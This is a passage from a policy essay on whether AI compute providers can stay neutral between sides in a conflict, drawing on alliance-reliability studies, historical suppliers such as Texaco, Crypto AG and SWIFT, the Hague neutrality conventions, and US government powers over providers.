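A supplier can intervene just by threatening to cut off supply. Before Lebanon's 2009 election, the United States publicly threatened to cut off aid if the side it opposed won, and Levin treats such threats as interventions. More recently, in an interview with the Ralph Bunche Institute, he discussed President Trump's open efforts to sway an election in Argentina as part of a tradition he calls "vote with us, or else". A cloud company would likewise take a side if it said it would leave the republic should the assembly's candidate win, even if it kept every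 server running. The earlier proposal to stop serving anyone who takes office by force is different, because it applies to whichever side uses force.

Voters may not punish a supplier that breaks its neutrality. *Public Opinion and Foreign Electoral Intervention* describes experiments in which Americans condemned foreign involvement more when it helped the opposing party than when it helped their own. If clients behave the same way, a provider that favours the winning faction will lose much of its reputation with the losers but less with the winners, with whom it now has to do business.

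### How often states keep their promises

Researchers count several kinds of treaty as alliances, including defence pacts and neutrality pacts, in which a state promises to stay out of its partner's wars. Leeds, Long and Mitchell (2000) reported that states honoured their alliance commitments in war about 75% of the time, and Leeds gave the same figure in *Alliance Reliability in Times of War* (2003). Berkemeier and Fuhrmann examined 1816 to 2003 in *Reassessing the fulfillment of alliance commitments in war* (2018) and found a rate of only 50%.

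The two totals differ because Berkemeier and Fuhrmann updated and extended the earlier data, and because reliability differed sharply between the earlier and later parts of their period. If half of their cases were new and the old ones still came out at 75%, states would have kept only a quarter of the new promises. So either later promises were much less reliable, or the revised data count fewer of the earlier ones as kept, or both.

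Sampling error is a minor concern here because the studies count known treaties and wars. The larger uncertainty is what counts as keeping a promise. An ally that sends weapons but no soldiers might have honoured one treaty and broken another, depending on the wording. It is similarly unclear whether a promise of continuity covers newer models.

Both totals cover alliance promises of every kind, so neither shows how often states keep promises of neutrality in particular. A promise of neutrality should usually be easier for a state to keep than a promise to fight, because the state only has to stay out of the war. Neutrality is harder for a compute provider, which may have to keep supplying a client while its own government objects.

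A research summary on PoliSciData reports that states with a neutrality or non-aggression pact were less likely to support forces fighting their partner's government, but no more likely to intervene directly for that government. The pacts seem to have restrained outsiders, but in favour of the government that had signed, since the rebels had no treaty of their own. A cloud company's contract with a ministry could work the same way. A promise never to help the ministry's enemies would favour the president and give the assembly no protection.

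### Choosing whom to help and what to promise

Outside supporters choose whom to help, which makes the effect of their help hard to measure. If they backed only sides that already had a 70% chance of winning, those sides would win 70% of the time even if the help had no effect.

Salehyan, Gleditsch and Cunningham (2011), in *Explaining External Support for Insurgent Groups*, found that support goes more often to moderately strong rebels, because outsiders must be willing to offer it and rebels must be willing to accept the conditions. Rebels were also more likely to get support when the government had foreign backing. That could bias a simple comparison the other way, since aided rebels would often face stronger opponents.

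Levin makes a similar argument about elections. A great power won't waste resources on a candidate who is bound to lose, and a candidate who expects to win won't want to owe a foreign power political favors. In 1958, the United States learned that the Soviet Union was secretly intervening in Venezuela's election and offered to help the other main candidate, who refused because he was confident of winning. Most interventions therefore happen in close races, and the three-point estimate applies mainly to those. Levin controls for public information such as growth and past results, but not for candidates' private polls.

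Some economists studying civil wars have tried to get around the problem by first predicting which wars would attract intervention, then testing whether predicted rather than actual intervention is associated with longer wars. They still found that help for rebels prolongs the fighting. The method works only with a factor that affects the length of a war solely by making intervention more likely, and such factors are rare.

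Selection could also hide a real effect. If Western governments tended to sponsor dictators who were already in trouble, their aid might have kept some of them in office, and Casey would still have found no overall association with survival.

Selection biases the recorded rate of kept promises in both directions. States mostly avoid signing treaties they expect to break, so the rate is probably higher than it would be if states had to make promises at random. States can also break a treaty before any war calls on it, as *Previous commitments & future promises* points out, and counts of wartime behaviour omit those breaches. But attackers have good reason to pick victims whose allies look unreliable, and the most credible promises may prevent the wars that would have tested them and so never enter the count. This may partly explain why one count found that the United States had fulfilled none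 of its alliance commitments since the Second World War, even though most of its alliances have lasted.

The first kind of selection is more worrying for clients of compute providers. A company will readily promise neutrality in countries where it expects no crisis. Ten years without a crisis there provide very little evidence of what the company would do in the republic if the president refused to leave office.

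### From states to companies

The studies of foreign help are useful mainly for showing that outside support can decide a close contest and that its effect depends on the kind of support. They provide much less evidence about how companies behave, partly because of how researchers collected the data. Levin left out private citizens acting on their own initiative, such as American consultants hired by a foreign party for its campaign. By the same rule, he would leave out a cloud company that favoured a candidate for commercial reasons, but if the company acted on Washington's orders, he would count the intervention as Washington's.

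His data are also a poor guide to impartial supply. He did not count election assistance as partisan if it was available to every party, and he excluded the seven elections in which the two great powers backed opposite sides.

The Uppsala Conflict Data Program, whose figures Han used, records non-state supporters of governments and rebels, so a company could in principle appear in its data. Each combination of supporter, recipient and opponent has a separate row for every year. But a company that promised to stay out of a war and did so would have no row, so nobody could use these data to work out how often companies keep such promises.

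Another limitation of the alliance figures is that they describe states, which usually decide for themselves whether to break a treaty and which no higher authority can reliably force to comply. A company is subject to courts, which could make its promises more reliable than a state's, but also to a host government, which could order it to break them. Suppose a provider would keep its promise 75% of the time if left alone, but its government would force it to break the promise in a fifth of those cases. The client could then rely on the provider only 60% of the time, and the company could not reduce the risk from its government by behaving better.

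## Historical suppliers that claimed to be neutral

Detailed records exist for a few suppliers that sold oil, cipher machines, reactor fuel or bank messaging to clients in conflict. Historians write more about suppliers that broke their word than about those that kept it, but these cases can still show what pressure a supplier came under, whether anyone could have caught it breaking a promise, and whether any breach mattered.

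### Texaco in the Spanish Civil War

In 1935 the Spanish Republic signed a contract that made Texaco, an American oil company, its main supplier. A year later army officers, soon led by Francisco Franco, rebelled against the elected government. Texaco had made no public pledge of neutrality. The Republic was relying on its contract and on American laws meant to keep companies out of foreign wars. Hochschild's *The Untold Story of the Texaco Oil Tycoon Who Loved Fascism* describes how Texaco's chief executive, Torkild Rieber, agreed to stop selling fuel to the Republic and guaranteed Franco all the oil he needed.

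The neutrality laws barred American ships from carrying oil to a country at war and American companies from selling to one on credit. These restrictions hindered Franco's Nationalists, who had no tankers and, because the Republic held Spain's gold, very little cash. Rieber broke both rules. Texaco's tankers left Texas with papers for Antwerp, Rotterdam or Amsterdam, and at sea their captains opened sealed orders to sail to Nationalist ports. The credit was nominally for 90 days, but the Nationalists paid when they could. Texaco also did not charge them for shipping, a hidden discount that a Spanish scholar discovered much later in the archives.

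Rieber also gave the Nationalists information. Texaco's Paris office collected reports from ports about tankers bound for the Republic and passed them on. In July 1937 it reported that the *Campoamor*, a Republican tanker carrying 10,000 tons of aviation fuel, was waiting near Bordeaux, newly painted black, and that much of the crew went ashore almost every evening. Four days later, while many of the crew were at a dance, an armed party boarded the ship and sailed it to a Nationalist port. During the war the Nationalists and their allies damaged, sank or captured at least 29 tankers bound for the Republic, though Texaco's reports may not have led to all of these losses.

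American customs agents soon noticed the false papers, and the FBI questioned Rieber. But President Roosevelt did not want a prosecution to draw him into the war, and Texaco was fined only $22,000 for extending credit. That was about 0.1% of its oil sales to the Nationalists, which came to at least $20 million. *Texaco and Ford*, from the Virtual Museum of the Spanish Civil War, records that the company kept supplying Franco afterwards. According to Corporate Knights, a business magazine, Rieber had switched sides without the consent of his board or shareholders, so the Republic's contract with a large corporation depended in practice on one man's politics.

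The amount of oil Texaco supplied is uncertain. The museum puts it at more than 3.5 million tons. Caruana and Rockoff (2006), in *An Elephant in the Garden*, estimate that all of Spain used 67,200 tonnes a month in 1935. At that rate, the country would have used only 2.2 million tonnes over the 33 months of the war. But armies burn a lot of fuel, and Hochschild counts 381 voyages by Texaco's own and chartered tankers, which could have carried 3.5 million tons at about 9,200 tons each. The museum's figure is therefore possible, but it looks high for one side of a divided country.

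Historians also differ on how much the oil mattered. Hochschild thinks it helped Franco win, and the museum calls Texaco's role crucial. Ridenour (2018), in *Soviet Sides with Democratic Spanish Republic*, quotes a Franco official who said the Nationalists could never have won without American oil, trucks and credit. But Ridenour is a partisan writer, and the remark covers companies like Ford and General Motors as well as Texaco. Martín-Aceña, Martínez Ruiz and Pons (2010), in *War and Economics*, attribute Franco's victory mainly to international factors and the Republic's early military defeats. Texaco's $20 million is equivalent to about 3% of the roughly $760 million they estimate he received in foreign loans and aid.

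Comparing the sums understates Texaco's importance, because Germany and Italy imported their own oil and could not have replaced Texaco's supply. Texaco's credit probably mattered most in the first months, when Franco had almost nothing to pay with. Caruana and Rockoff note that Franco later earned hard currency by exporting raw materials and used it to buy oil from American companies. By then another company could probably have taken Texaco's place.

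In 1940, the British and American governments stopped all oil shipments to Spain for about five weeks, which caused immediate alarm in Madrid. Caruana and Rockoff judge that the embargo was surprisingly effective in keeping Franco from joining the war on Germany's side, although he never had to explain his reasons. It worked because the British navy could turn away every other supplier. Texaco could not have done that on its own, so if it had refused to supply Franco in 1936, the refusal would have hurt him only until he found another seller.

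The episode also ended Rieber's freedom to choose his customers. Time's *OIL* reported that Texaco's sales to Spain had been approaching 100,000 tons a month when the British decided they should be about 25,000. Rieber tried to negotiate, but Roosevelt then introduced licences for oil exports. Rieber lost his job that year after the press revealed that Germans he had hired were spying for Berlin. Franco, who had by then paid off the wartime debt, made him the chief American buyer for Spain's state oil company. Franco kept his promise of rewards after victory, though a provider should usually discount such promises from a faction.

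### The Non-Intervention Agreement

Unlike Texaco, most European governments promised to arm neither side. Britain and France organised the Non-Intervention Agreement in the late summer of 1936, and more than two dozen governments joined, including Germany, Italy and the Soviet Union, which all sent weapons anyway. The committee that was supposed to supervise the agreement included the governments that were breaking it.

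Abstention hurt the Republic more than it hurt Franco's rebels. At the start of the war, the Republic controlled most of Spain's industry and about $715 million in gold, so it could buy arms abroad. The rebels had almost no industry and relied on gifts and foreign loans. Martín-Aceña and colleagues argue that the agreement took away much of the Republic's economic advantage, because suppliers in the democracies would no longer sell to it. Germany and Italy gave Franco large amounts of credit. Stalin demanded gold from the Republic, and the equipment he sent never matched what Germany and Italy supplied in quantity or quality. The Republic therefore got less for its money, although the two sides ended up with almost the same foreign funds, $769 million for the Republic and $760 million for Franco.

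The agreement may also have pushed the Republic towards a less neutral supplier. In 1936 its finance minister sent 510 tonnes of gold to Moscow. He may have feared that the agreement's signatories would freeze the gold if he moved it to London or Paris. Historians still argue about this, since the Republic was selling other gold in Paris without difficulty at the time. Soviet agents may also have pressed him to send the gold as a guarantee of payment.

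In the invented republic, the president might likewise have a foreign ally with spare chips, while the assembly has money but no one willing to sell it compute. A provider considering abstention therefore needs to know who else is likely to supply each side.

### Crypto AG

Crypto AG, a Swiss company, sold more than 120 governments machines for encrypting diplomatic and military messages. Many of these governments had good reason not to buy such machines from a superpower, and Switzerland's neutrality made the company look safe. However, Switzerland's cabinet, the Federal Council (2021), told parliament that foreign intelligence services had jointly owned the company since the 1970s. The owners, the American CIA and West Germany's BND, had it sell manipulated machines whose messages they could read.

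Reputation did not restrain Crypto AG in the way Klein and Leffler described, because its owners, the CIA and the BND, cared far more about reading governments' messages than about future profits. They valued the company's reputation for neutrality because it persuaded governments to trust the company with their secrets. A provider's reputation for honesty is reassuring only if the client knows who owns the provider and what the owner wants.

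Customers had little chance of discovering the breach themselves. A government could confirm that a machine scrambled its messages, but finding a deliberate weakness in the design required expert codebreakers, whom most buyers lacked. In 1992 Iran arrested a Crypto AG salesman, Hans Bühler, on suspicion of spying and held him for nine months. Bühler had not known about the scheme, but after his release he made his suspicions public, and newspapers reported claims that the machines were rigged. The company denied the claims and continued selling the machines.

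The host state was better placed to expose the scheme, but its intelligence service kept quiet. SecurityWeek reported a parliamentary finding that Swiss intelligence had known since 1993 that foreign services were behind the company. The Swiss service used this knowledge to decrypt foreign messages itself and did not tell the responsible minister. According to Swissinfo, people in the defence ministry destroyed files between 2011 and 2014, and the ministers then in office learned of the affair only in autumn 2019. Journalists exposed the operation in February 2020, about fifty years after it began and two years after it ended.

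Even then, hardly anyone punished Switzerland. Swissinfo noted that the governments under surveillance stayed particularly quiet, because complaining would have meant admitting their own negligence. The public part of the parliamentary report described the operation as legal.

Its effect on particular disputes is difficult to judge. American officials reportedly read Egyptian messages during the Camp David peace talks in 1978 and passed information about Argentina's forces to Britain during the Falklands War in 1982. In both of these major disputes, one party relied on a supplier that secretly belonged to its opponent or its opponent's friend. But Britain had many other advantages in the Falklands, so the intercepted messages may have affected how hard it was for Britain to win more than they affected the result.

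### Uranium for Tarapur

A government can also be an outside supplier. In 1963 the United States agreed to provide enriched uranium for India's Tarapur power station, which American companies were to build. India tested a nuclear explosive in 1974, and in 1978 Congress passed a law requiring buyers of American nuclear fuel to accept international safeguards on all their nuclear facilities. India refused because it had accepted no such condition in 1963.

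President Carter tried to keep both promises. When India's prime minister visited in June 1978, Carter pledged to make every effort "consistent with American law" to keep supplying fuel to Tarapur, according to ThePrint. The new law gave Washington about two years to change India's mind. The pledge was worth little if India held firm, because Carter could then stop the deliveries without breaking it.

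India asked for 19.8 tonnes of fuel for its Tarapur nuclear plant in September 1978 and a similar amount a year later. The Christian Science Monitor's *India pleased with plans by US to sell it uranium* (1980) reported that the United States held up both requests while it pressed for broader safeguards. It changed course in May 1980, largely because it wanted closer ties with India during the conflicts in Afghanistan and Iran. The U.S. Senate held two days of hearings before Carter formally approved the exports, then allowed them by 48 votes to 46. Tarapur's fuel supply had come to depend on a narrow vote in a foreign legislature and on conflicts unrelated to the plant.

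The reprieve did not last. In 1982 India's foreign minister told the upper house of parliament that the United States could not supply the fuel and had proposed that France take over (Rajya Sabha, 1982). But the Wisconsin Project's *Tarapur*, a legal brief making the American case, argued that France was only acting on behalf of the United States, which could therefore still suspend deliveries if India broke the agreement. It also warned that the United States would lose this leverage by 1993.

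Withholding fuel failed to make India accept the new safeguards. A power reactor runs for a year or more between refuellings, which gave India time to hold out, and Washington helped it find another source of fuel.

### The fuel bank in Kazakhstan

One remedy for such a cut-off is a reserve that the supplier does not control. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities, owns one at a metallurgical plant in Oskemen, Kazakhstan. The IAEA says it holds 90 tonnes of low-enriched uranium, enough to make fuel that could power a large city for three years. Governments and other donors gave $150 million, meant to cover about 20 years of operation, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *IAEA fuel bank begins operation*.

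A country that wants fuel from the bank has to go through the following steps, which the IAEA has published:

1. Exceptional circumstances must have disrupted the supply of fuel to one of its nuclear power plants.
2. The country must be unable to get the fuel on the market, from another government or by any other means.
3. The IAEA's latest safeguards report must have concluded that the country has not diverted any declared nuclear material.
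4. The IAEA's Board of Governors must not be considering any safeguards problem there.
5. The country must have a comprehensive safeguards agreement, which covers all its nuclear material.
6. The IAEA's Director General decides whether the request meets these criteria and keeps the Board informed.
7. The country signs a supply agreement and pays the full cost of restocking the bank.
8. The plant prepares the uranium and sends it by train to a facility that can begin turning it into fuel.

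After delivery, the country may use the uranium only to make fuel for a power reactor, and it needs the IAEA's agreement to enrich the uranium further, reprocess it or pass it on.

This is fairly close to the outside body proposed earlier for judging exceptions to a provider's promise. The Board approved the criteria in December 2010, years before the bank held any fuel (Arms Control Association, 2015). The Director General applies them, so a government that has just cut off a country has no vote on that country's request. The Director General also decides on releases from a separate reserve at Angarsk in Russia, according to NTI, a nuclear security organisation. But Russia holds that uranium and would have to hand it over, whereas the IAEA already owns the stock in Kazakhstan.

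The Director General may not be able to judge every case. The Carnegie Endowment (2009) criticised an earlier proposal under which he would have had to rule out technical or commercial reasons for a disruption. The IAEA does not see the contracts between suppliers and buyers, so it cannot say with authority which side broke the deal. The final criteria instead refer to "exceptional circumstances", which is easier to apply. A supplier could still claim it had stopped deliveries over an unpaid bill, and the Director General would have to decide whether to believe it.

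John Ritch, then head of the World Nuclear Association, an industry group, raised a more basic objection. According to World Nuclear News' *IAEA approves global nuclear fuel bank*, he said nobody had explained why governments would deny fuel to a country that was meeting its commitments and then supply it through the IAEA. The advance criteria partly address this objection, since those governments no longer have to agree to each release. But the bank would not have helped India in 1980. India had refused safeguards on all its facilities, so it would have failed at the fifth step. The bank protects a country from a supplier that acts arbitrarily, but not from one that demands something the bank also requires.

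The bank has operated since October 2019, when its first uranium arrived (World Nuclear News, *IAEA fuel bank receives first delivery of uranium*). No country is publicly known to have drawn on it, perhaps because suppliers see no point in cutting off a country the bank could supply, or because no eligible country has run out of other options. Shipping the uranium out could also be harder than approving its release. World Nuclear News' *IAEA approves 'fuel bank' agreements* describes a transit agreement that lets the IAEA move uranium through Russia, but that route may not help a country in conflict with Russia.

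### SWIFT

SWIFT is a Belgian cooperative that carries payment messages between banks. It does not move the money, but a bank without access has to arrange international payments by slower and less reliable means. More than 11,000 institutions in over 200 countries use it. SWIFT presents itself as neutral and leaves decisions about sanctions to governments. In 2014, after campaigners called on it to disconnect Israeli and Russian banks, it replied that it would not respond to political pressure by cutting off institutions on its own initiative.

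SWIFT's clients have a say in its governance, but this gave Iranian banks little protection. The banks that use SWIFT own it, with shares based on how much they use it, and elect its board. Central banks from the Group of Ten, a club of rich economies, oversee it, led by Belgium's. This resembles the arrangement suggested earlier, in which a compute provider's clients would choose trustees to guard its supply terms. The biggest users and overseers are mostly Western, so an Iranian bank had little influence over either, and no vote of the members could exempt SWIFT from European law.

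In 2012, pressure over Iran's nuclear programme tested the claim to neutrality of SWIFT, which carries payment messages between banks. A US Senate committee backed a bill that threatened SWIFT and its directors with penalties if it kept serving sanctioned Iranian banks. In March the European Union banned messaging services for the Iranian banks on its own sanctions list, and SWIFT disconnected them within days. It reconnected most of them in 2016, after Iran agreed to limits on its nuclear programme.

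SWIFT's claim to neutrality suffered more damage in 2018, when it gave way to the United States after promising, in effect, to obey its less powerful host state. The United States had left the Iran nuclear agreement and was restoring its sanctions. European law no longer required SWIFT to cut off Iranian banks, and the EU had even forbidden European companies to comply with many of the American measures. SWIFT suspended some of the banks anyway, saying it was acting to protect the stability of the global financial system.

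The European Union ordered another cut-off on 2 March 2022, a week after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, giving SWIFT ten days to disconnect seven Russian banks. The first list left out Sberbank, Russia's largest bank, and Gazprombank, both of which handled European payments for Russian energy. The EU added Sberbank in June. Whether a client kept its SWIFT service thus depended on whether European governments could do without the payments it handled.

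SWIFT's neutrality had also failed earlier, in a less visible way. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, it gave the US Treasury large amounts of international payment data in response to secret legal demands. Most of its users learned of this only when newspapers revealed it in 2006. A bank could have had uninterrupted service while SWIFT passed its records to a government the bank regarded as hostile.

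The effect of the disconnections is hard to separate from that of other sanctions. Iran's oil exports fell sharply in 2012, but Europe also stopped buying Iranian oil that year, and the United States was threatening foreign banks that dealt with Iran. Russia continued its war, partly by using banks that were still connected. After threats in 2014, it had also started building its own messaging network, which had few foreign users in 2022 but could carry messages between banks inside Russia.

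### Where compute differs

The suppliers in these cases had very different rules and owners, but except for the fuel bank, which has not been tested, none stayed neutral once a powerful state close to it badly wanted something else. Texaco is a partial exception, because Roosevelt tolerated its breach for years and acted only when the oil might help Germany. Ownership by clients and a neutral location did little to help. The most promising safeguard was to give someone else control of the reserve before the dispute.

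That safeguard depends on the client being able to store what is supplied. A chip that sits idle today does not provide twice as much computing tomorrow, so a client that rents chips has no reserve to use after its supplier cuts it off.

| Supply | What a client can keep in reserve | When a cut-off hurts |
|---|---|---|
| Oil | Weeks or months of fuel | When the tanks run low |
| Cipher machines | The machines themselves | Years later, as they age or break |
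| Reactor fuel | One or more refuellings | At the next missed refuelling |
| Bank messaging | Nothing | At once |
| Chips the client owns | The chips themselves | Years later, as they age or break |
| Rented chips and hosted models | No computing time; perhaps a copy of an open-weight model | At once |

Chips that a client owns are most like Crypto AG's machines, because the main worry is that someone has tampered with them. Rented compute adds to that worry, because the provider can change the system at any time and change it back before anyone inspects it. Crypto AG, by contrast, had to build a weakness into machines that customers kept in their own offices, where an expert could in principle have found it.

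Switching suppliers was easier for the Spanish Republic than it would be for many users of AI. Oil from another company would run the same trucks, and the Republic's tankers kept bringing it fuel after Texaco stopped supplying it. A ministry that relied on one company's hosted model might have to rewrite its software and retest its work before it could use another. But a faction with a working network connection can rent chips on another continent without waiting for a ship that an enemy could torpedo.

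A compute reserve modelled on the fuel bank would need spare chips ready to run. These would fall behind newer chips within a few years, whereas uranium keeps its value for decades. At an assumed $40,000 per installed chip, the fuel bank's entire $150 million would buy 3,750, fewer than either faction in the republic wants, and leave nothing for power or replacements. The reserve could earn money by renting out its chips in normal times, but supplying a country in a crisis would then mean cutting off paying customers elsewhere.

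A neutral compute provider would also have to act much faster than the IAEA and enforce rules that are harder to check. The IAEA can take weeks to complete the paperwork and deliver fuel by train because the reactor usually still has some. A faction trying to survive a two-day coup would need chips that night. Inspectors can also check whether uranium has gone into a power reactor, but chips are harder to monitor because they can switch from running a hospital's records to choosing military targets within hours.

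SWIFT is the closest match for rented compute, because in both cases the service stops when the supplier disconnects the client. But a bank needs SWIFT mainly because other banks use it, so a rival network is almost useless until thousands of banks join. A faction can use another company's chips even if nobody else does, which should make compute easier to replace. It would be harder to replace if the United States ordered the disconnection, because it could give the same order to all five of the largest owners of AI compute.

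## What the law requires, permits and can override

Most of the written rules on what neutral businesses can sell to people at war come from a 1907 conference at The Hague. They bind states and cover wars between states, so they settle very little about the invented republic. But the delegates had to decide which supplies a neutral country could leave to its merchants and which it had to stop, and hosted AI raises the same problem.

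### Guns, cables and warships

*Convention (V) respecting the Rights and Duties of Neutral Powers and Persons* (1907), usually called Hague Convention V, covers war on land. Under Article 7, a neutral state need not stop private exports of weapons, or of anything else an army can use, to a country at war. Under Article 8, it need not stop a country at war from using telegraph or telephone cables, whether the state or a company owns them. If it restricts either, Article 9 requires it to apply the restriction equally to both sides.

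The second sentence of Article 9 matters more for AI. It requires the neutral state to make sure that private cable owners also treat both sides equally. No such rule covers private arms exporters, so an arms dealer in a neutral country can sell to one army and refuse the other. A cable company that blocks one army's telegrams, however, has to block the other's. This is the closest the Hague rules come to requiring a company to supply both sides impartially.

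*Convention (XIII) concerning the Rights and Duties of Neutral Powers* covers war at sea. Article 6 forbids a neutral government to supply warships, ammunition or other war material to a country at war, even indirectly. Article 7 does not require it to stop private exports, and the same rule applies on land. Article 8 makes an exception for ships. A neutral government must use the means at its disposal to stop anyone in its territory from arming a vessel if it has reason to believe the vessel will fight a country with which the government is at peace. It must be just as vigilant in preventing the departure of such a vessel if it was adapted for war there.

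### The *Alabama*

The rule about ships owes a lot to the *Alabama*, a warship built in Liverpool during the American Civil War. Britain declared itself neutral in May 1861, and an 1819 law already forbade equipping foreign warships, but agents of the Confederacy (the rebel southern states) got around its wording. The ship left the yard unarmed, known only as No. 290, and took on its guns near Terceira, in the Azores, from two other ships sent from Britain. Renamed the *Alabama*, it captured or destroyed about seventy American vessels. HISTORY.com's *Alabama claims* (2009) puts the losses to all the British-built cruisers at more than 250 merchant ships, and says 700 more moved to foreign flags.

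In 1871 the United States and Britain agreed to let five arbitrators decide who should pay. They also agreed on the rules, which *The Geneva Award in the "Alabama" Claims* reprints. A neutral government had to use "due diligence" to stop ships from arming or leaving for war, and could not let either side use its ports as a naval base.

The arbitrators found that Britain had failed to do this, according to the award printed in The London Gazette in September 1872. American diplomats had warned the British government while the yard was still building the ship, but the order to detain it came too late. The arbitrators rejected the excuse that British law had been too weak to stop the ship. They also held that a neutral government must take care in exact proportion to the risk that its failure would create for either side. The award required Britain to pay $15.5 million in gold but did not require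 the shipbuilders to pay anything.

Britain's liability for Confederate ships depended on what its officials could have known and prevented. The arbitrators cleared it over several cruisers, and they held it responsible only for what the *Shenandoah* did after secretly recruiting men in Melbourne. They also refused to award the United States compensation for the cost of chasing the cruisers or for its shipowners' lost future earnings.

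If a similar rule covered AI, the host state would have a strong reason to police its providers. The more decisive their help could be, the more care the state would owe the other side. The state would also find it harder to plead ignorance than in 1862, because Heim and colleagues found that billing and hardware records can reveal a very large computing job.

### Is a hosted model a cable or a warship?

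A standard hosted model resembles a cable in that it is open to the public, it serves both hospitals and armies, and its owner does not choose what clients send. If the comparison holds, a neutral state could leave the service open to both sides, but would have to prevent the owner from cutting off only one of them.

The comparison with a cable weakens when a model might choose the target and write the order to attack, because a cable only carries the order. The 1871 rules covered ships "specially adapted, in whole or in part" for war, and a company that trains a model on one army's drone footage has adapted it in much the same sense. Unlike a warship, which leaves port, a hosted model keeps running on neutral soil for as long as the war lasts, and in that respect it resembles a port that one navy uses as a base.

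A leased cluster may be even harder to defend legally. Under Article 3 of Hague Convention V, a country at war may not build a wireless station on neutral territory to communicate with its forces. It also may not use a purely military station that it built there before the war and never opened to public messages. Article 5 requires the neutral state to prevent both. A defence ministry that rents an entire cluster abroad for its own use is doing something similar. Its lawyers might therefore want it to share machines with the public, but its security staff would strongly object.

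| Supply in 1907 | Neutral state's duty | Private owner's freedom | Nearest AI equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arms and other army goods | May allow exports; any restriction must cover both sides | Can sell to one side only | Delivered chips |
| Public telegraph cable | May leave it open; must see that owners treat both sides equally | Can restrict one side only by restricting both | Standard hosted model or shared cloud |
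| Military wireless station | Must prevent it | None | Cluster reserved for one army |
| Warship | Must try to stop its arming and departure | None | Model adapted for one side's fighting |

The law is probably best read as treating ordinary hosted models like cables, and a model that a company adapts for one side's combat more like a warship. This reading rests on analogy, since Article 8 mentions only telegraphs, telephones and wireless. A government that wanted to stop a sale could argue that a model is nothing like them.

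The rules for warships visiting neutral ports resemble continuity. Under Hague Convention XIII, a damaged warship may make the repairs it needs to be seaworthy, but none that add to its fighting force. It can generally take on enough fuel to reach its nearest home port, and must then wait three months before refuelling in the same neutral country. A compute provider could similarly fix faults and keep current models running while refusing both sides new chips and new models.

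The preamble also discourages neutral states from changing their rules during a war, except where experience shows they must do so to protect their own rights. Clients would benefit if compute providers showed the same restraint, because a provider that rewrites its terms of service during a crisis can favour one side without technically breaking a promise.

### How lawyers apply these rules now

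The *Tallinn Manual*, a study of how international law applies to cyber operations, is the best-known attempt to update the rules. Its experts agreed unanimously that the law of neutrality covers cyber operations in wars between states. They also treated private data centres on neutral territory as neutral, even if the owner is from a country at war.

An American company's data centre in Ireland would be neutral in a war between the United States and some other country. The enemy would have to respect its neutrality, and the United States could not fight from it. But the company would still be subject to American law, so building abroad protects clients better from the supplier's enemies than from the supplier's own government.

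That protection also has limits. CCDCOE, a NATO-accredited cyber defence centre, says the experts struggled with attacks whose effects spill into neutral countries. They agreed that foreseeable effects might break the law of neutrality, but thought states were unlikely to call off an otherwise lawful attack over trivial ones. They wanted to balance a neutral country's right to be left alone against a warring country's right to fight effectively. A neutral data centre might therefore have to put up with some disruption.

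The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) has warned that providing digital services to an army can expose a technology company's staff and equipment to attack. The ICRC itself stays neutral by keeping out of hostilities and political controversies, so that both sides will let it help people. It is also impartial, which means it gives help according to need rather than supplying everyone on the same terms. If the cloud company in the republic followed this principle, it would offer its 5,000 spare chips to hospitals before ministries, and would probably refuse to run either faction's intelligence analysis.

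*The Law of Neutrality in Cyberspace* (2021) divides a neutral state's duties into abstention, prevention, impartiality and acquiescence. Some scholars, including Oona Hathaway and Scott Shapiro, think the older duty of impartiality no longer applies when one side is clearly the aggressor. They argue that because states have outlawed aggressive war, other countries may arm the victim without joining the war. Many Western governments acted on a similar view when they armed Ukraine. A provider would find this view hard to apply because both sides usually claim to be the victim, and it may have no authoritative ruling to rely on.

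### Civil conflicts and companies

Both Hague conventions apply only if every country at war has joined them, and a faction cannot join. The *Alabama* case could arise from a civil war because Britain had recognised the Confederacy as a party to a war and later agreed with the United States to arbitrate. Governments now very rarely give rebels that status. International law generally forbids governments to arm rebels in another country but usually lets them help a recognised government that asks, although lawyers disagree about how far this permission extends once a civil war has begun. If the host state still recognised the president of the republic, these rules would favour him over the assembly.

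The conventions also contain little about companies. Under Hague Convention V, citizens of a neutral state are neutral but lose this status if they act in favour of one side. Selling supplies to one side does not count as acting in its favour if the seller does not live in the other side's territory and the supplies do not come from there. A cloud company could break the second condition almost by accident if its software sent one army's work to a data centre in the enemy's country. These rules only affect how a country at war may treat the seller, so they give a client no claim against a provider that drops it.

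*Digital Switzerlands* (2019), by the law professor Kristen Eichensehr, examines whether technology companies could themselves be neutral. The phrase comes from Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, who in 2017 called on the industry to become a "trusted and neutral digital Switzerland". The idea combines the claims that the companies are on a par with governments and that they are neutral between them. Eichensehr took both claims seriously. The companies have enormous numbers of users abroad and sometimes resist governments, and people may be freer when a powerful company and a powerful government check each other. But a company that wants to look neutral may stand by while a government attacks its users.

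Unlike a company, Switzerland has its own territory, laws and army. A neutral state that resists an invasion commits no hostile act under the Hague rules, whereas a company that resists its host state may be breaking the law. Microsoft's experience shows how much weaker a company is than its host state. It refused to give American prosecutors emails it stored in Ireland, and an appeals court sided with it in 2016. In 2018 Congress passed the CLOUD Act, which covers such data, and the Supreme Court dismissed the case as moot. Microsoft had supported the new law, but Congress could have passed it over the company's objections.

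Another objection is that nobody elected these companies. Few people would complain if a cloud company defied a junta, but many would if it defied an elected government with a valid warrant. Calling the company neutral does not distinguish between these cases. Eichensehr's idea is more useful for describing how companies can delay and bargain with governments than for predicting that they will win.

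### What the American government can order

Since the five largest owners of AI compute are American, the powers of the US government matter most. The table gives the main ones.

| Power | Who acts | What they must find | What courts can review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export controls (Export Control Reform Act, 2018) | The Commerce Department, with other departments voting on the Entity List, a trade blacklist | For that list, reasonable cause to believe the client threatens US security or foreign policy interests | Very little beyond constitutional claims and claims that officials exceeded the law |
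| Sanctions (International Emergency Economic Powers Act, 1977) | The president declares an emergency; the Treasury usually names the targets | An unusual and extraordinary threat, largely from abroad, and a target that fits the president's order | Whether the decision was lawful and reasonable, often with secret evidence and great deference |
| Compulsory production (Defense Production Act, 1950) | The president, or departments acting for him | That the order is necessary or appropriate for national defence; rationing a civilian market takes further findings | Whether officials stayed within the law, though its wording leaves judges little to check |
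| Data warrants (Stored Communications Act, 1986, and CLOUD Act, 2018) | Prosecutors apply to a judge | Probable cause to expect evidence of a crime | A judge approves the warrant first, and the provider can contest it |
| Foreign intelligence (Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act) | The attorney general and the director of national intelligence | That they are seeking foreign intelligence from foreigners outside the United States | A special court reviews the yearly programme but not each target; providers can contest orders |
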